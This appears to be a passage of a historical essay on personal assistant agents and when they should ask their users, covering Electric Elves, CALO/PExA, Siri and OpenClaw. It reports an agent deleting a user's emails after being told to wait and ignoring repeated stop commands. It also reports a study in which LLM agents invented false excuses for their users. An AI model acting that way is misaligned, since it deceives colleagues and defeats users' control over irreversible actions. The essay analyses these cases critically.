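Longer response times also made Friday ask less. The number of states in which it asked stayed fairly steady as response times rose, then dropped quickly at a point that depended on the penalty for asking. Small errors in the settings used in the office made little difference to the policy, but with other settings they could change it considerably, especially errors in the value placed on a meeting that went ahead without the user.

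### Rules that users could set

Users sometimes knew things that the designers did not. For example, a user who always answers when at their desk would want Friday to always ask them there, but few people could express that as a probability distribution. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave users a form where they could forbid or require a situation or an action.

Some users forbade their Friday to move meetings into the lunch hour. Others required it to ask them in certain situations instead of deciding alone. One such rule applied five minutes before a meeting if the other participants had already been told whether the user would attend.

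The constraints also ruled out actions that might lead to a forbidden situation. If a user forbade meetings at noon and had one at 11:30, Friday could not delay it by half an hour. If every action available in a state might lead to a forbidden state, the algorithm forbade that state too, so Friday also had to avoid earlier actions that might lead to it.

The algorithm ranked actions first by whether they obeyed the user's prohibitions, then by how many requirements they could satisfy, and last by expected utility, so no amount of convenience to the group could outweigh a prohibition. Scerri and colleagues proved that a Friday agent starting from a state the algorithm had marked as safe had zero probability of violating a prohibition. But the proof holds only within the model. If the sensors placed the user in the wrong building, a rule about what to do when the user was in the office might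 not apply when it should.

They also tested all the users' constraints together, which gave ten distinct rules. The rules eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version they tested and reduced the average number of permitted actions in each remaining state from about 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly its square root. The calculation also became 28% faster for the office model and 53% faster for the largest of three enlarged versions.

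Even with all ten rules, many strategies remained open, and no individual user was able or willing to supply ten rules. Friday still needed the MDP to choose among the actions the rules allowed.

### Strategies in the office

Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of four simple strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations, assuming the user did not move, and compared the results with what the MDP did. In the last column, "act" means that Friday made the decision if nobody had answered.

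| User's location | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act | What the MDP did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Small meeting, active participant** | | | | | |
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Delay twice, ask, delay, act |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | Delay twice, ask, act |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, act |
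| **Large meeting, passive participant** | | | | | |
| Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | Delay twice, ask, act |
| Away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | Delay twice, ask, act |
| At the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, act |

The enormous negative numbers come from a penalty for waiting that grows exponentially, and are not realistic estimates of anyone's losses. The original design performed so badly under the model because it could wait forever. Asking first and then acting is much better than acting at once in five of the six cases. It makes no difference when the user is away from the department before a large meeting, presumably because an answer is so unlikely to arrive in time.

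Scerri and colleagues report that the best simple strategy matched the MDP's behaviour almost exactly if one ignores the initial delays. That omission matters because in four of the six cases Friday delayed the meeting twice before asking its user anything, and the delays are what everyone else notices. The MDP was also built from the same theory as the calculated values, so the match shows that the theory was implemented faithfully, but not that the costs were right.

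The office records show that, for most users, about half of the monitored meetings moved, including regular meetings cancelled for travel or similar reasons. Friday usually made at least half of these changes autonomously, counting repeated delays of one meeting as a single change, and users made the rest. The records do not show how often a user would have disagreed with an autonomous delay. The group exchanged very few emails about delayed meetings while the system was running, which suggests that people relied on their Fridays to tell others.

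The auctions needed less flexibility. Agents chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and people intervened in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. In one auction, the system appointed a speaker whose winning bid was "willing but not capable".

The team leader also needed a way to overrule an auction even when every bid was correct, because each user could control only their own Friday's bid and not the combined result. Scerri and colleagues had pointed out in their 2000 paper that two junior people might properly volunteer for a demonstration that a head of department would want someone more senior to give. An auction might also pick the same willing speaker week after week.

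The research meetings and the pattern of bids were much the same each week, so one strategy was enough. Scerri and colleagues replaced the general MDP code for closing an auction with three lines that implemented *e*A, which gives the leader time to choose before the agent does. They replayed three of the recorded auctions with the new code. It closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the MDP. In a four-day auction, the largest difference would be less than six hours.

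### Strategies outside the office

In another experiment, Scerri and colleagues tested whether strategies with several steps were useful beyond this one office. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, who differed in decision quality and response time. Each group included one agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else. The penalty for waiting grew exponentially, at a rate that varied from group to group.

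In 70% of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the agent usually did best to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When it grew quickly, the agent usually did best to give that person a short time to answer and then act itself. Longer strategies were most useful between these extremes, but they usually had fewer than eight steps.

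The 70% figure depends on how the experimenters drew their random groups, and it would probably change with a different range of costs. It is based on calculated utilities, and no people took part. Still, it shows that several transfers can be optimal under a fairly wide range of assumptions, including many unrelated to meetings.

### Whether the failures stopped

Scerri and colleagues' main evidence for the second design is that the Fridays never repeated any of the four early failures. They attribute this to how the MDP compares outcomes. It heavily penalizes wrongly cancelling a meeting, so Friday asks before cancelling. It penalizes one long delay less than many short ones, so Friday chooses the long one. When Friday's judgement is poor and the user hasn't answered, it can delay the meeting and wait longer instead of guessing. The remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as asking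 a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

The claim about serious failures is believable because, in a group of ten, people would notice if an agent cancelled another meeting with the director. But the people reporting the success had designed and used the system themselves, and they did not run the two designs side by side. They also acknowledge that user feedback was too subjective to establish whether a decision was the best available. Their evidence is therefore weaker for small mistakes, such as a delay that slightly inconvenienced three people but drew no complaints.

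One of the repairs also depended little on the theory. The designers limited each Friday to three delays per meeting, so it could no longer delay a meeting 50 times. They could have added that limit to the decision trees in an afternoon, but the old Friday still would not have learned to choose one long delay over three short ones.

The second design still made each decision in isolation. If two people were late for the same meeting, one person's Friday agent might interrupt its user even though the other's was about to delay the meeting anyway. Scerri and colleagues left this for future work because predicting what other agents will do makes the calculation much harder. They also suggested that when a decision could be reversed, an agent might act first and let the user undo it.

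An MDP assumes that the agent can observe its current state, but Friday had only indirect evidence of where its user was and what they intended to do. It used the user's location to estimate when they would arrive. A user who had left for the meeting could look the same for several minutes as one who had gone out for coffee, even though the right action was different for each.

Members of the group later turned to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent assigns a probability to each state it might be in and updates these probabilities with new evidence. If a user doesn't answer, the agent can treat the silence as evidence about where they are. These models are much harder to solve because the agent has to plan for every possible combination of probabilities, not just for each state.

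## Electric Elves among colleagues: privacy, excuses and changed habits

Friday continually posted its user's location on a web page, and its calculations about when to ask the user did not cover this. People often used the page because it saved them from having to look for each other, but Scerri and colleagues report that users felt they had less privacy.

Members of the project revisited these effects in Tambe, Bowring and colleagues' retrospective, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008). They had designed the project to study how software agents coordinate, and had not expected privacy and social norms to become research problems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI systems that went wrong, lists the article under "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms". That heading fits only some of the cases, since in others users bent the norms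 themselves with their agents' help.

### Privacy when the agent is right

Tambe and colleagues describe a user who was in his office with the door locked, and someone found him there because his Friday had correctly reported his location on a web page. A locked door lets people avoid visitors without having to turn anyone away. He lost that option when his location was posted, and more accurate sensors would only have made the problem worse.

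Friday needed its user's location to estimate when they would reach a meeting, but the other participants could plan with just the estimate, such as a message that someone would be ten minutes late. The web page also showed them where the person was, even when no meeting was due.

The agents' combined records could reveal things that no single message did. One senior researcher, for example, was late only for meetings with students. Each student knew only about their own meetings and might have blamed a busy day, but the combined records suggested that the researcher cared less about students' time. An agent that predicts lateness well has to learn this kind of pattern. If it then delays the researcher's student meetings in advance, the students can see the pattern too.

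Ratings of people's importance also leaked. An agent that reschedules meetings can hardly work without such numbers, an example being the value for its user's presence that Friday used in its calculation.

Restricting access to the ratings would help only partly, because an agent's actions can reveal them. In a simplified version of Friday's calculation, with invented numbers, two people are late for similar meetings. Each has an 80% chance of arriving if the meeting starts 15 minutes later, and a delay carries a penalty of 2. The delay is worthwhile if 0.8 times the value of the person's presence exceeds 2, so the value must be above 2.5. If the agents delay the professor's meeting but start the student's on time, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the professor's rating is above 2.5 and the student's is below it.

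Lunch orders raised a more familiar concern, the security of credit card numbers. Users still relied on Friday for lunch so heavily that the owner of a local Subway restaurant said of the computers, "we might have to think about marketing to them".

### Letting the agent refuse

The auctions for the research talk made refusals unusually visible, because a monitoring tool displayed the bids while the auction was open. In one auction that Scerri and colleagues reproduce, the Friday of Jay Modi, a group member, had bid that he was capable but unwilling, which few people would say so bluntly to a colleague's face.

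Tambe and colleagues found that users let a cautious agent decline presentations for them. Their co-workers attributed the refusals to the agent, so users did not need an excuse and gave less offence.

This works only because the agent sometimes decides alone. If Friday had always passed on its user's own answer, everyone would have known that a refusal came from the user. But if seven agents decline, three because their users said no and four because their users never replied, a team leader who sees only the bids cannot tell the two groups apart. A user who wants to avoid giving the talk can therefore ignore the question, and the cautious agent will decline for them. In one of the real auctions, only four of the nine users had bids in when the agent chose a speaker, and no one could tell from the bids whether the other five were busy, away or deliberately silent.

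The theory behind Friday treats a user's response time as random, which fits poorly with deliberate silence. A user who is avoiding the question will not answer it however long the agent waits. The agent can treat the silence as a refusal, which gives the user what they wanted, or volunteer them anyway, as Tambe's Friday once did.

Users also filled their calendars to look busy to colleagues. A false entry could mislead Friday too, which relied on the calendar.

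Others volunteered for presentations when they knew they could not be chosen, presumably getting credit for being willing without having to prepare a talk. Doing this by claiming to be willing but not capable was risky, since one such bid won.

People also use these tactics in offices without agents, but the agents made some of them easier and turned them into data. If people bid according to how they want to look, an auction rewards those who are best at avoiding the job.

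### Excuses that agents make up

Friday could decline a presentation but could not invent a reason for doing so, whereas an agent built around a large language model can do both. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) tested in *Trilemma* whether such agents would invent reasons without being told to. They simulated a company's workspace on Slack, an office messaging service, where personal agents had to assign four employees to two tasks.

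Bob, an engineer, could work only on the first task, and Dan, a product manager, only on the second. Each task also needed one of two data scientists, Alice and Carol. Alice and Carol had both told colleagues outside the team, in private messages, that they avoided Bob because of repeated harassment and sexist comments, and had asked them not to pass this on. Their agents could read the messages.

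Alice's and Carol's agents had instructions to handle the assignment without waiting for approval, so they could not ask their users. Dan's agent chaired the discussion and pressed anyone who turned down a task to give the real reason. An agent trying to keep its user away from Bob could give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain and risk a deadlock, or give in and accept the first task.

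Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, ten times each. This produced 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, and 135 of them tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 107 made false claims about scheduling or about who suited which task, or presented a true but minor consideration as the real reason. For example, an agent might claim that Alice was well suited to the second task, although she had told a colleague in a private message that she was unprepared for it.

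Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed that their user was avoiding Bob. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29%, and a stronger, more specific one reduced it to 1%. But most runs still ended without a valid work assignment, because neither agent would give in.

The rate of false excuses is probably lower in real offices than in the study by Taraz and colleagues, who deliberately removed easy alternatives, for example by leaving the only other data scientist off the project. They also used a language model to judge which statements were deceptive, and the agents often remarked that they might be in a test. Still, a real agent could plausibly be told to act alone, have a secret to keep and be asked by a colleague to explain its actions.

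The simulation had no human colleagues, so it cannot show whom they would blame for an agent's lie. In Electric Elves, people attributed a refusal to the agent. If Carol found out that Alice's agent had lied about a scheduling conflict, she might also blame the agent, or she might assume that Alice had told it what to say and blame Alice for an excuse that Alice had never seen.

### Users who adapted to their agents

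Some users of Electric Elves began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case their Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting. Their colleagues may have welcomed this, but the agents were supposed to fit in with people's habits rather than change them. For a user with 250 meetings in seven months, arriving two minutes early every time would add up to a little over eight hours.

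An agent also looks better than it is when users adapt to it. A user who arrives early gives Friday fewer chances to make a mistake, so its record can improve without any improvement in its judgement. To measure how well Friday predicted lateness, the researchers would have needed to know how users behaved before those users started working around it.

Tambe and colleagues also found that users were unsettled when a learning agent changed its behaviour without warning, even if the change was an improvement. Suppose a user has learned that Friday always asks before delaying a meeting, and has stopped keeping track of the time. If Friday learns enough to decide alone, its decisions may improve on average, but the user still expects to be asked. This supports Shneiderman's argument that people need to be able to predict what a program will do. It also complicates Maes's hope for agents that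 learn their users' habits, because users learn to rely on how the agent behaves while it is still learning.

A warning before each change would help, but it would be another interruption. An agent could save up its improvements and announce them together, but it would then keep making some mistakes for longer than necessary.

### The Travel Elves at DARPA

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had funded Electric Elves and liked the results enough to ask for its own version. The office agents depended on detailed information about people's calendars. DARPA instead got a different application, the Travel Elves, which monitored travel.

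The deployment took the project's agents outside the university where they were developed. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) write in *Beyond the elves* that "things did not go exactly as planned". The article's subtitle, *Making intelligent agents intelligent*, suggests that they blamed the agents' limited intelligence more than any reluctance among users. The experience also led them to new research.

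The Travel Elves differed from the office agents in their job, their users and the organisation around them, so it is impossible to tell from the trouble at DARPA which difference mattered most. The trouble is still a reason to doubt that an agent which works well for its builders will work equally well elsewhere.

### What ten users can show about acceptance

Scerri and colleagues say that most users felt comfortable with their agents and often used their services, which they attribute to the absence of catastrophically bad decisions. Daily use by a number of people began only after the new decision method replaced the unreliable decision trees. This is the closest the project comes to a before-and-after comparison in the same office. It fits the view that people accept an agent once it stops making serious mistakes. But by then the users had also had more time to get used to their agents,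 which could have had the same effect.

The users were a group of researchers and a project assistant, and occasional visitors got temporary agents. Several users were students, and the system was their own group's research project, so opting out may have been awkward. They also understood how Friday worked and had professional reasons to put up with its faults. A sales team without that knowledge or those reasons might soon have switched the agents off.

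Use fell sharply after December 2000, so the record of heavy use covers only seven months. Scerri and colleagues attribute the decline to graduations and people moving away, so it is not evidence that people had tired of the system. It kept running for a smaller number of users.

The researchers had no comparison group. They could have followed a similar group without agents, or switched the Fridays off in alternate months, and counted late arrivals, minutes wasted waiting and emails about delays. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much time the agents saved or whether the saving was worth the loss of privacy.

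The stories of what went wrong may not be typical. Both retrospectives appeared in an issue of *AI Magazine* largely about failures and their lessons (Vol. 29 No. 2, 2008), which was a reason to pick the most instructive mishaps. The stories also don't show how often people used their agents as an excuse or how many of the ten did so.

They are better evidence that such things can happen, since one well-documented case is enough to show that. The choice of users may even strengthen the evidence on privacy, because these people had built the tracking system and knew what it recorded, yet still felt they had lost privacy. People who had no part in building it would probably mind more. The excuses are harder to generalise from, because users who know exactly how an agent decides are best placed to exploit it.

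## CALO, 2003–2008: rules set by the user and judgement left to the agent

DARPA, which had funded Electric Elves, also paid for a much larger effort to build an office assistant. According to *An introduction to CALO* (2017), DARPA divided the grant between two institutions. Carnegie Mellon University worked on RADAR, which was meant to help busy managers with email, meetings and quarterly reports. SRI, a research institute in California, led CALO (Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes), which had a broader goal and involved 20 more research institutions.

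CALO's time and task manager was the Project Execution Assistant, or PExA. Karen Myers of SRI built it with colleagues including Milind Tambe, whose own assistant agent, Friday, had once cancelled a meeting with his division director. They delivered a version to the CALO project in 2006. PExA could schedule meetings, claim expenses and help with larger jobs such as arranging a client's visit. Each user had their own PExA, which exchanged information and tasks with those of other users. It changed real calendars and sent real emails, but only simulated purchases and conference registrations.

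The user decided which tasks to hand over. PExA then worked mostly alone within limits the user had set, and asked the user to supply missing information or confirm important decisions. Its developers therefore had to decide how the user would set those limits and what PExA would do where the user had set none.

### Two formulations of adjustable autonomy

Myers and Tambe had already written about this choice. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) claim that the acceptance of many multi-agent systems in daily life "crucially depends" on effective policies for adjustable autonomy. They use the term to mean an agent's strategies for selecting whether the agent itself, a human user or another agent makes the decision when an action is needed.

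If this claim is right, an agent that is excellent at scheduling could still fail because it consults people at the wrong times, and a mediocre one might stay in use if it asked at the right times. The claim comes from a position paper and is best treated as a hypothesis. The history of Electric Elves fits it, but that system was used in a single office of researchers.

The paper presents two formulations, user-based and agent-based autonomy, and related work by its authors explains both. Myers and her SRI colleague David Morley had developed the user-based kind, in which the user writes rules about which actions and decisions the agent must bring to the user. Tambe's group had used the agent-based kind in Electric Elves. The agent itself calculated when to transfer control, and users could add constraints, as Scerri and colleagues describe.

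### Rules for permission and consultation

In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) tried out user-set rules in a prototype called TIGER, which directed trucks and helicopters that gathered information for a relief team after a simulated hurricane in Central America. The human commander could not manage every vehicle but still needed some control over them.

Each agent decided whether to respond to an event, which plan to use, and how to fill in the plan's details, such as a destination. Myers and Morley define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it may make these decisions on its own.

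The commander could restrict the agent's autonomy with two kinds of rule. A permission requirement lists actions that the agent can choose but must get approved before it takes them, such as abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement lists decisions that the agent must leave to the commander, such as where to put a staging base.

Both kinds of rule have two parts. One is the context in which the rule applies, which can include the agent's beliefs (its stored information about the world), the goal it is pursuing and what it is doing at the time. The other is the action or decision that the rule covers. Here are two invented rules for a calendar, written in this form:

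| Part of the rule | Permission requirement | Consultation requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In plain words | "Get my permission before cancelling a meeting with a client." | "When I'm at my desk, consult me about new times for meetings with the director." |
| Context | Any | The agent believes the user is at their desk, and its goal is to reschedule a meeting with the director |
| What the rule covers | Cancelling a meeting, if a client is attending | The choice of the new time |

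TIGER's agents checked whether a plan needed permission only after they had found the plans that suited the situation and ranked them. If the best plan needed permission, the agent asked the commander for it. If the commander refused, the agent considered the next plan, and continued until it found one it could use or had none left.

This procedure could go wrong in an office. Suppose the agent's first choice is to cancel a client meeting and its second is to move it to next week. The user refuses the cancellation because the client is already in the lobby. The refusal removes that plan from the list, but the agent doesn't learn the reason. Since it needs permission only to cancel, it then moves the meeting to next week without asking.

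The consultation requirement in the table is modelled on one of Myers and Morley's, which applied only when the agent was in radio contact with its commander. When out of contact, the agent chose the staging base itself. A rule like this lets users specify in a few words what the agent should do when they are away, whereas Electric Elves needed a model of response times. The rule is much cruder than that model, because it counts a user who is at their desk but on the phone for an hour as available. The procedure Myers and Morley describe also has no step for a request that nobody answers.

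### A case that neither rule foresaw

Suppose the user has a meeting at 10:00 with a client who is flying home at 14:00. The user is held up at a hospital, so the agent moves the meeting to 16:00, the next free slot in the user's calendar. The permission requirement doesn't apply because the agent is not cancelling anything, and the consultation requirement doesn't apply because the client is not the director. But the client will have left by 16:00, so for them the move amounts to a cancellation.

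Myers and Morley assume a "permissive environment", in which the agent acts alone unless a rule requires otherwise. They chose this default because they were interested in work where agents need a lot of autonomy. It suits a truck in a disaster area, which would otherwise stop at every washed-out bridge to wait for instructions.

A calendar agent could instead ask by default and act alone only when a rule allows it. It would then have asked about the 16:00 slot, and a user with a phone in the waiting room could have stopped it. But it would also ask about moving a coffee with a colleague by ten minutes, and about similar changes, until the user had written enough exemptions. Users can't write rules for cases they haven't thought of, so the default probably matters more than any individual rule.

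The user can at least correct the rules after a mistake. In *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001), the supervisor's policies influence agents while they are running, so a user could add "or moving it by more than an hour" to the rule as soon as the client complained. That would prevent the same mistake, but it would not stop the agent from delaying a meeting by half an hour when the client has a taxi waiting.

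Adding more rules can create conflicts between them. Users of TIGER could also give guidance on how agents should do their tasks. If one piece of guidance recommended an action and another advised against it, TIGER followed whichever came first in a set order. It could not detect conflicts that arose only from an action's later effects.

In a calendar, for example, the conflict between "see new clients within one working day" and "keep Fridays free" may not be apparent until a new client writes on a Thursday evening. Myers and Morley suggest that an agent might start a discussion with the user when following guidance would interfere with the agent's goals, but they leave this for future work. Such an agent would need some judgement of its own to recognise when to start that discussion.

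### Comparing rules with calculation

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when the user sets the rules. A user who has required permission for cancelling client meetings knows that the agent will ask, as long as it correctly identifies the clients. When the agent judges for itself whether to ask, the user has to anticipate the result of a calculation. Friday asked in far fewer situations once the expected response time passed a certain point, so a user who became slower to answer messages might have found that it suddenly started making decisions without asking.

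Rules set by the user also take more effort, because the user has to write them and then answer the prompts they produce. In Electric Elves no individual user was able or willing to supply ten rules. If half of a busy user's 250 meetings over seven months had moved, a rule requiring permission for every change would have produced about 125 prompts, or four a week. That seems tolerable, but an assistant that also handled email and purchases would ask far more often. Leaving the judgement to the agent spares the user most of this work, although somebody still has to put a number on how bad it is to miss a meeting or waste a colleague's time.

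Agent-based autonomy has an advantage in unforeseen cases, but only in those its model can represent. Friday's policy contained an action for every state in its model, including combinations of place, time and silence that no user had considered. The client's flight would have been outside that model, as it was outside the two rules, so neither kind of agent could have taken it into account.

The difference is perhaps greatest when the user wants to know why the agent did something. PExA recorded its current tasks, the procedures it was using and the decisions it had made, and an explanation component used this record to answer questions. In one example, a user asks PExA why it is buying office equipment. PExA replies that the user asked for the purchase and had told it to wait for two approvals whenever the price is above $2,500. The user can check whether that is true and change the rule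 if it is too strict.

An accurate explanation from an agent that maximises expected utility would be harder to use. The agent might report that waiting for a reply had an expected utility of 28.0 and acting now had one of 31.4. A better explanation would name the deciding factor, for example that the user usually takes an hour to answer messages on the phone. Even then, the user might not know which setting to change.

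### How PExA combined them

PExA followed rules set by the user in some cases and used its own judgement in others. Users could write rules that required it to get permission ("Obtain permission before scheduling any meetings after 5:00") or to consult them ("Let me choose airline flights"). When a team member was falling behind, PExA instead relied on a partially observable Markov decision process, the method that members of the Electric Elves group had turned to when they could not be sure what a user was doing. PExA asked the person whether they would finish on time, and gave the task to someone else if they said no or did not answer soon enough.

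The division makes some sense. A user who dislikes evening meetings knows this in advance and can easily say so. Few people could write a rule for how long to wait for a colleague who may or may not be working on a slide, because the answer depends on the deadline, the colleague's record and what else is at stake.

PExA also learned from its users. Its scheduler offered a few possible times for a meeting and built a model of the user's preferences from the ones they picked. The developers expected users to come to trust the scheduler and let it make more decisions alone, including whether to accept a meeting request and how much to reveal when negotiating a time with others.

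However, learning what a user likes does not settle what the agent may do. AI Engineer's *Personal agents* points out that remembering someone's preference for afternoon meetings doesn't give an assistant permission to send an invitation. The scheduler could learn to propose better times, but the user still decided whether it could accept meetings.

### Offering help unasked

The rules and calculations described so far mostly concern tasks the user has already handed over. Myers also worked with Neil Yorke-Smith on what an assistant should do beyond its instructions.

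*A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) allows for users who delegate inconsistent or impossible tasks. PExA checked requests for such problems before accepting them. If a user told it to register them for a conference they could not afford, it would point out the shortfall and suggest ways around it, such as applying for a travel grant or postponing the purchase of a laptop.

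Two years later, Myers and Yorke-Smith went further, arguing in *Proactivity in an Intentionally Helpful Personal Assistive Agent* (2007) that an assistant should anticipate needs, opportunities and problems and act on its own initiative. Their follow-up to this position paper, *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (2007), describes the properties such behaviour should have and presents a design for an agent that could produce it.

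PExA had the most reason to speak up when it had information its user lacked. An overloaded user may have lost track of a deadline or a budget that the program is still monitoring. LookOut had estimated how likely the user was to want help, but that estimate is less useful here because users cannot want help with a problem they haven't noticed. A reminder about a deadline is valuable only if the user has forgotten the deadline, so the program has to estimate what the user already knows.

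The developers illustrated this with an imaginary user called Helen, whose company was supposed to pay her conference fee. As the payment deadline approached, PExA had received no confirmation from the procurement department. Without being asked, it raised the problem and recommended paying with Helen's own credit card, but it paid only after she agreed.

PExA was bolder with Helen's colleagues. Later in the same story, it noticed that Dave was late preparing two demonstrations for a sponsor's visit and had little free time, so it gave one of them to Alice. The story doesn't show Dave or Alice agreeing to this. A deployed version might have asked them, since PExA normally began moving a task by asking the person who was late. But Alice would be doing extra work because Helen's agent had decided it, and a rule written by Helen would not necessarily protect Alice.

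### What CALO's test users said about trust

PExA's developers found in informal studies that users had little patience with bad scheduling suggestions. The scheduler learned from examples, so its worst suggestions were likely to come in the first weeks. The developers added a setup phase in which users stated some general preferences, so that the scheduler could make reasonable suggestions before it had many examples. As of 2007, they had not yet done a comprehensive evaluation.

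In 2008 Alyssa Glass, Deborah McGuinness and Michael Wolverton published a study of trust among CALO's test users. They conducted structured interviews and grouped the answers into eight themes. Some themes concerned usability, such as users feeling ignored when the system didn't show that it had registered a correction. Others concerned the sources of CALO's information, how much detail it gave about its work, and whether it met users' expectations. Users also wanted to be able to check its results before they let it act alone.

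Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton concluded that explanations could deal with most of these concerns. That is plausible for questions about where the agent got its information and why it acted. If a user can see that the agent took a meeting time from an old email, they can correct the time instead of giving up on the agent. Explanations seem less likely to help a user whose corrections have no effect, because that user needs a system that responds to corrections.

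The interviews are evidence of what people found lacking in an unfinished prototype. They cannot show how much trust would have risen with better explanations, because the study did not compare users who had them with users who did not. McGuinness had also worked on PExA, including its explanation tools, so she had reason to think well of them. A clear explanation will also sometimes reveal that the agent had a bad reason, and the user should then trust it less.

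### From CALO to Siri

SRI traces the origins of Siri to CALO. Apple introduced Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and millions of people acquired it. Siri did a much narrower job than PExA. Users typically spoke one command at a time, to set an alarm, check the weather or send a text message, and Siri carried it out immediately.

Working this way avoids most of the difficulty of deciding when to ask. A user who says "wake me at seven" has just authorised the action and is still holding the phone, so if the assistant needs to know whether they mean tomorrow or Saturday, they can answer in a few seconds. They are also looking at the screen, so they can easily spot a wrong time.

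Siri showed the user each text message and asked for confirmation before sending it, because the message would go to another person and Siri might have misheard the words or chosen the wrong contact. This approval prompt worked well enough because the user was present and had only one short message to check.

AI Engineer distinguishes an assistant's understanding of its user, its record of unfinished work, and its authority to act. A single command leaves almost no unfinished work to record, and giving the command authorizes the assistant to carry it out. PExA's users, however, could hand over the planning of a sponsor's visit and still be answering PExA's questions a week later. Early voice assistants generally did not take on jobs that long.

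## OpenClaw, 2026: a mailbox deleted after the order to wait

OpenClaw is an open-source program that does long jobs early voice assistants did not, often while its user is away. It became popular in early 2026. Its founder, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI soon afterwards, according to Halder's *Meta AI Researcher Flags OpenClaw Agent Mishap, Raises Safety Concerns*.

A user typically installs OpenClaw on their own computer, connects it to a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, and sends it instructions through a messaging app. Early users often ran it on a Mac mini and wrote to it on WhatsApp, according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the assistant can then run any command on the computer, read and change files, use the network, and message anyone if the user has connected WhatsApp.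 The developers call it "both a product and an experiment" and advise users to start with the smallest access that still works.

That advice conflicts with the reason people install OpenClaw, since an assistant that can reach only the calendar can't sort the mail. Some employers thought the risk too great, and Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that executives at Meta and other companies banned it from work machines. Although the best-known mishap involved no attacker, security researchers worried in particular about attackers because OpenClaw can read private data, communicate with the outside world and read text from strangers, as The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) explains.

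### Summer Yue's mailbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had let OpenClaw work on an unimportant test inbox for several weeks, and it had gained her trust. In late February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She described what followed in posts on X, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog with a description of her screenshot.

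The agent was running commands that searched Yue's Gmail account and moved messages to the bin. One command, labelled the "nuclear option" in a comment, was meant to bin everything from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands. Yue ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

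TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. In a message that Landymore quotes, the agent later told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archiving doesn't delete emails, and Gmail normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days, so Yue may well have recovered them all.

### How the instruction could disappear

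Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising of a conversation that has nearly filled the context window, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. In an invented example, the window holds 200,000 tokens and each email takes up 400. A test inbox of 100 emails needs 40,000 tokens, so the instruction to wait stays in the window throughout. A real inbox of 3,000 emails needs 1.2 million tokens, and the window is full after about 500 emails.

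According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the software summarises only the older part of the conversation and keeps recent messages intact. Documentation for a release shortly before the incident (OpenClaw (2026)) lists automatic compaction as on by default. Yue's instruction would have been among the oldest text, so the model would have had to summarise it, while the latest lists of emails stayed intact. A summary such as "the user wants old mail cleared out, except for the messages on this list" would describe the job fairly well but omit the order to wait. On its next run, the model would have only that summary of the earlier conversation.

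The summary kept the job but dropped the order to wait, so the agent carried on without a limit. If it had dropped the job instead, the agent would have had nothing to do and would have caused no harm. The test inbox could not have revealed this fault if it never filled the context window, however many weeks Yue ran the agent on it.

OpenClaw already had a partial remedy. Before compaction, it could give the model an extra turn, hidden from the user, to save lasting notes to disk. But the model had to identify the order to wait as worth saving.

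### How far the evidence supports this account

The explanation is plausible, but it depends on Yue's account, and she was not certain of it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that neither the session logs nor any developer analysis is public. CoClaw is not a very reliable source. For example, it reports that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, whereas she wrote that she had deleted every such instruction she could find. She added that she might have missed one and hadn't figured this part out yet. A leftover instruction to take the initiative could have caused the deletions without any compaction, or made them more likely once compaction had removed the order to wait.

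When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The reply is weak evidence against her explanation because it may not reflect what was in the context window when the deletions began. Her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, and language models readily agree with accusations.

Compaction is also a poor explanation for the agent's failure to stop. Yue's messages from 6:01 onwards were new, and compaction keeps recent messages. Yue's messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and carried on anyway; the screenshot is consistent with both.

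### An order to remember and a permission to enforce

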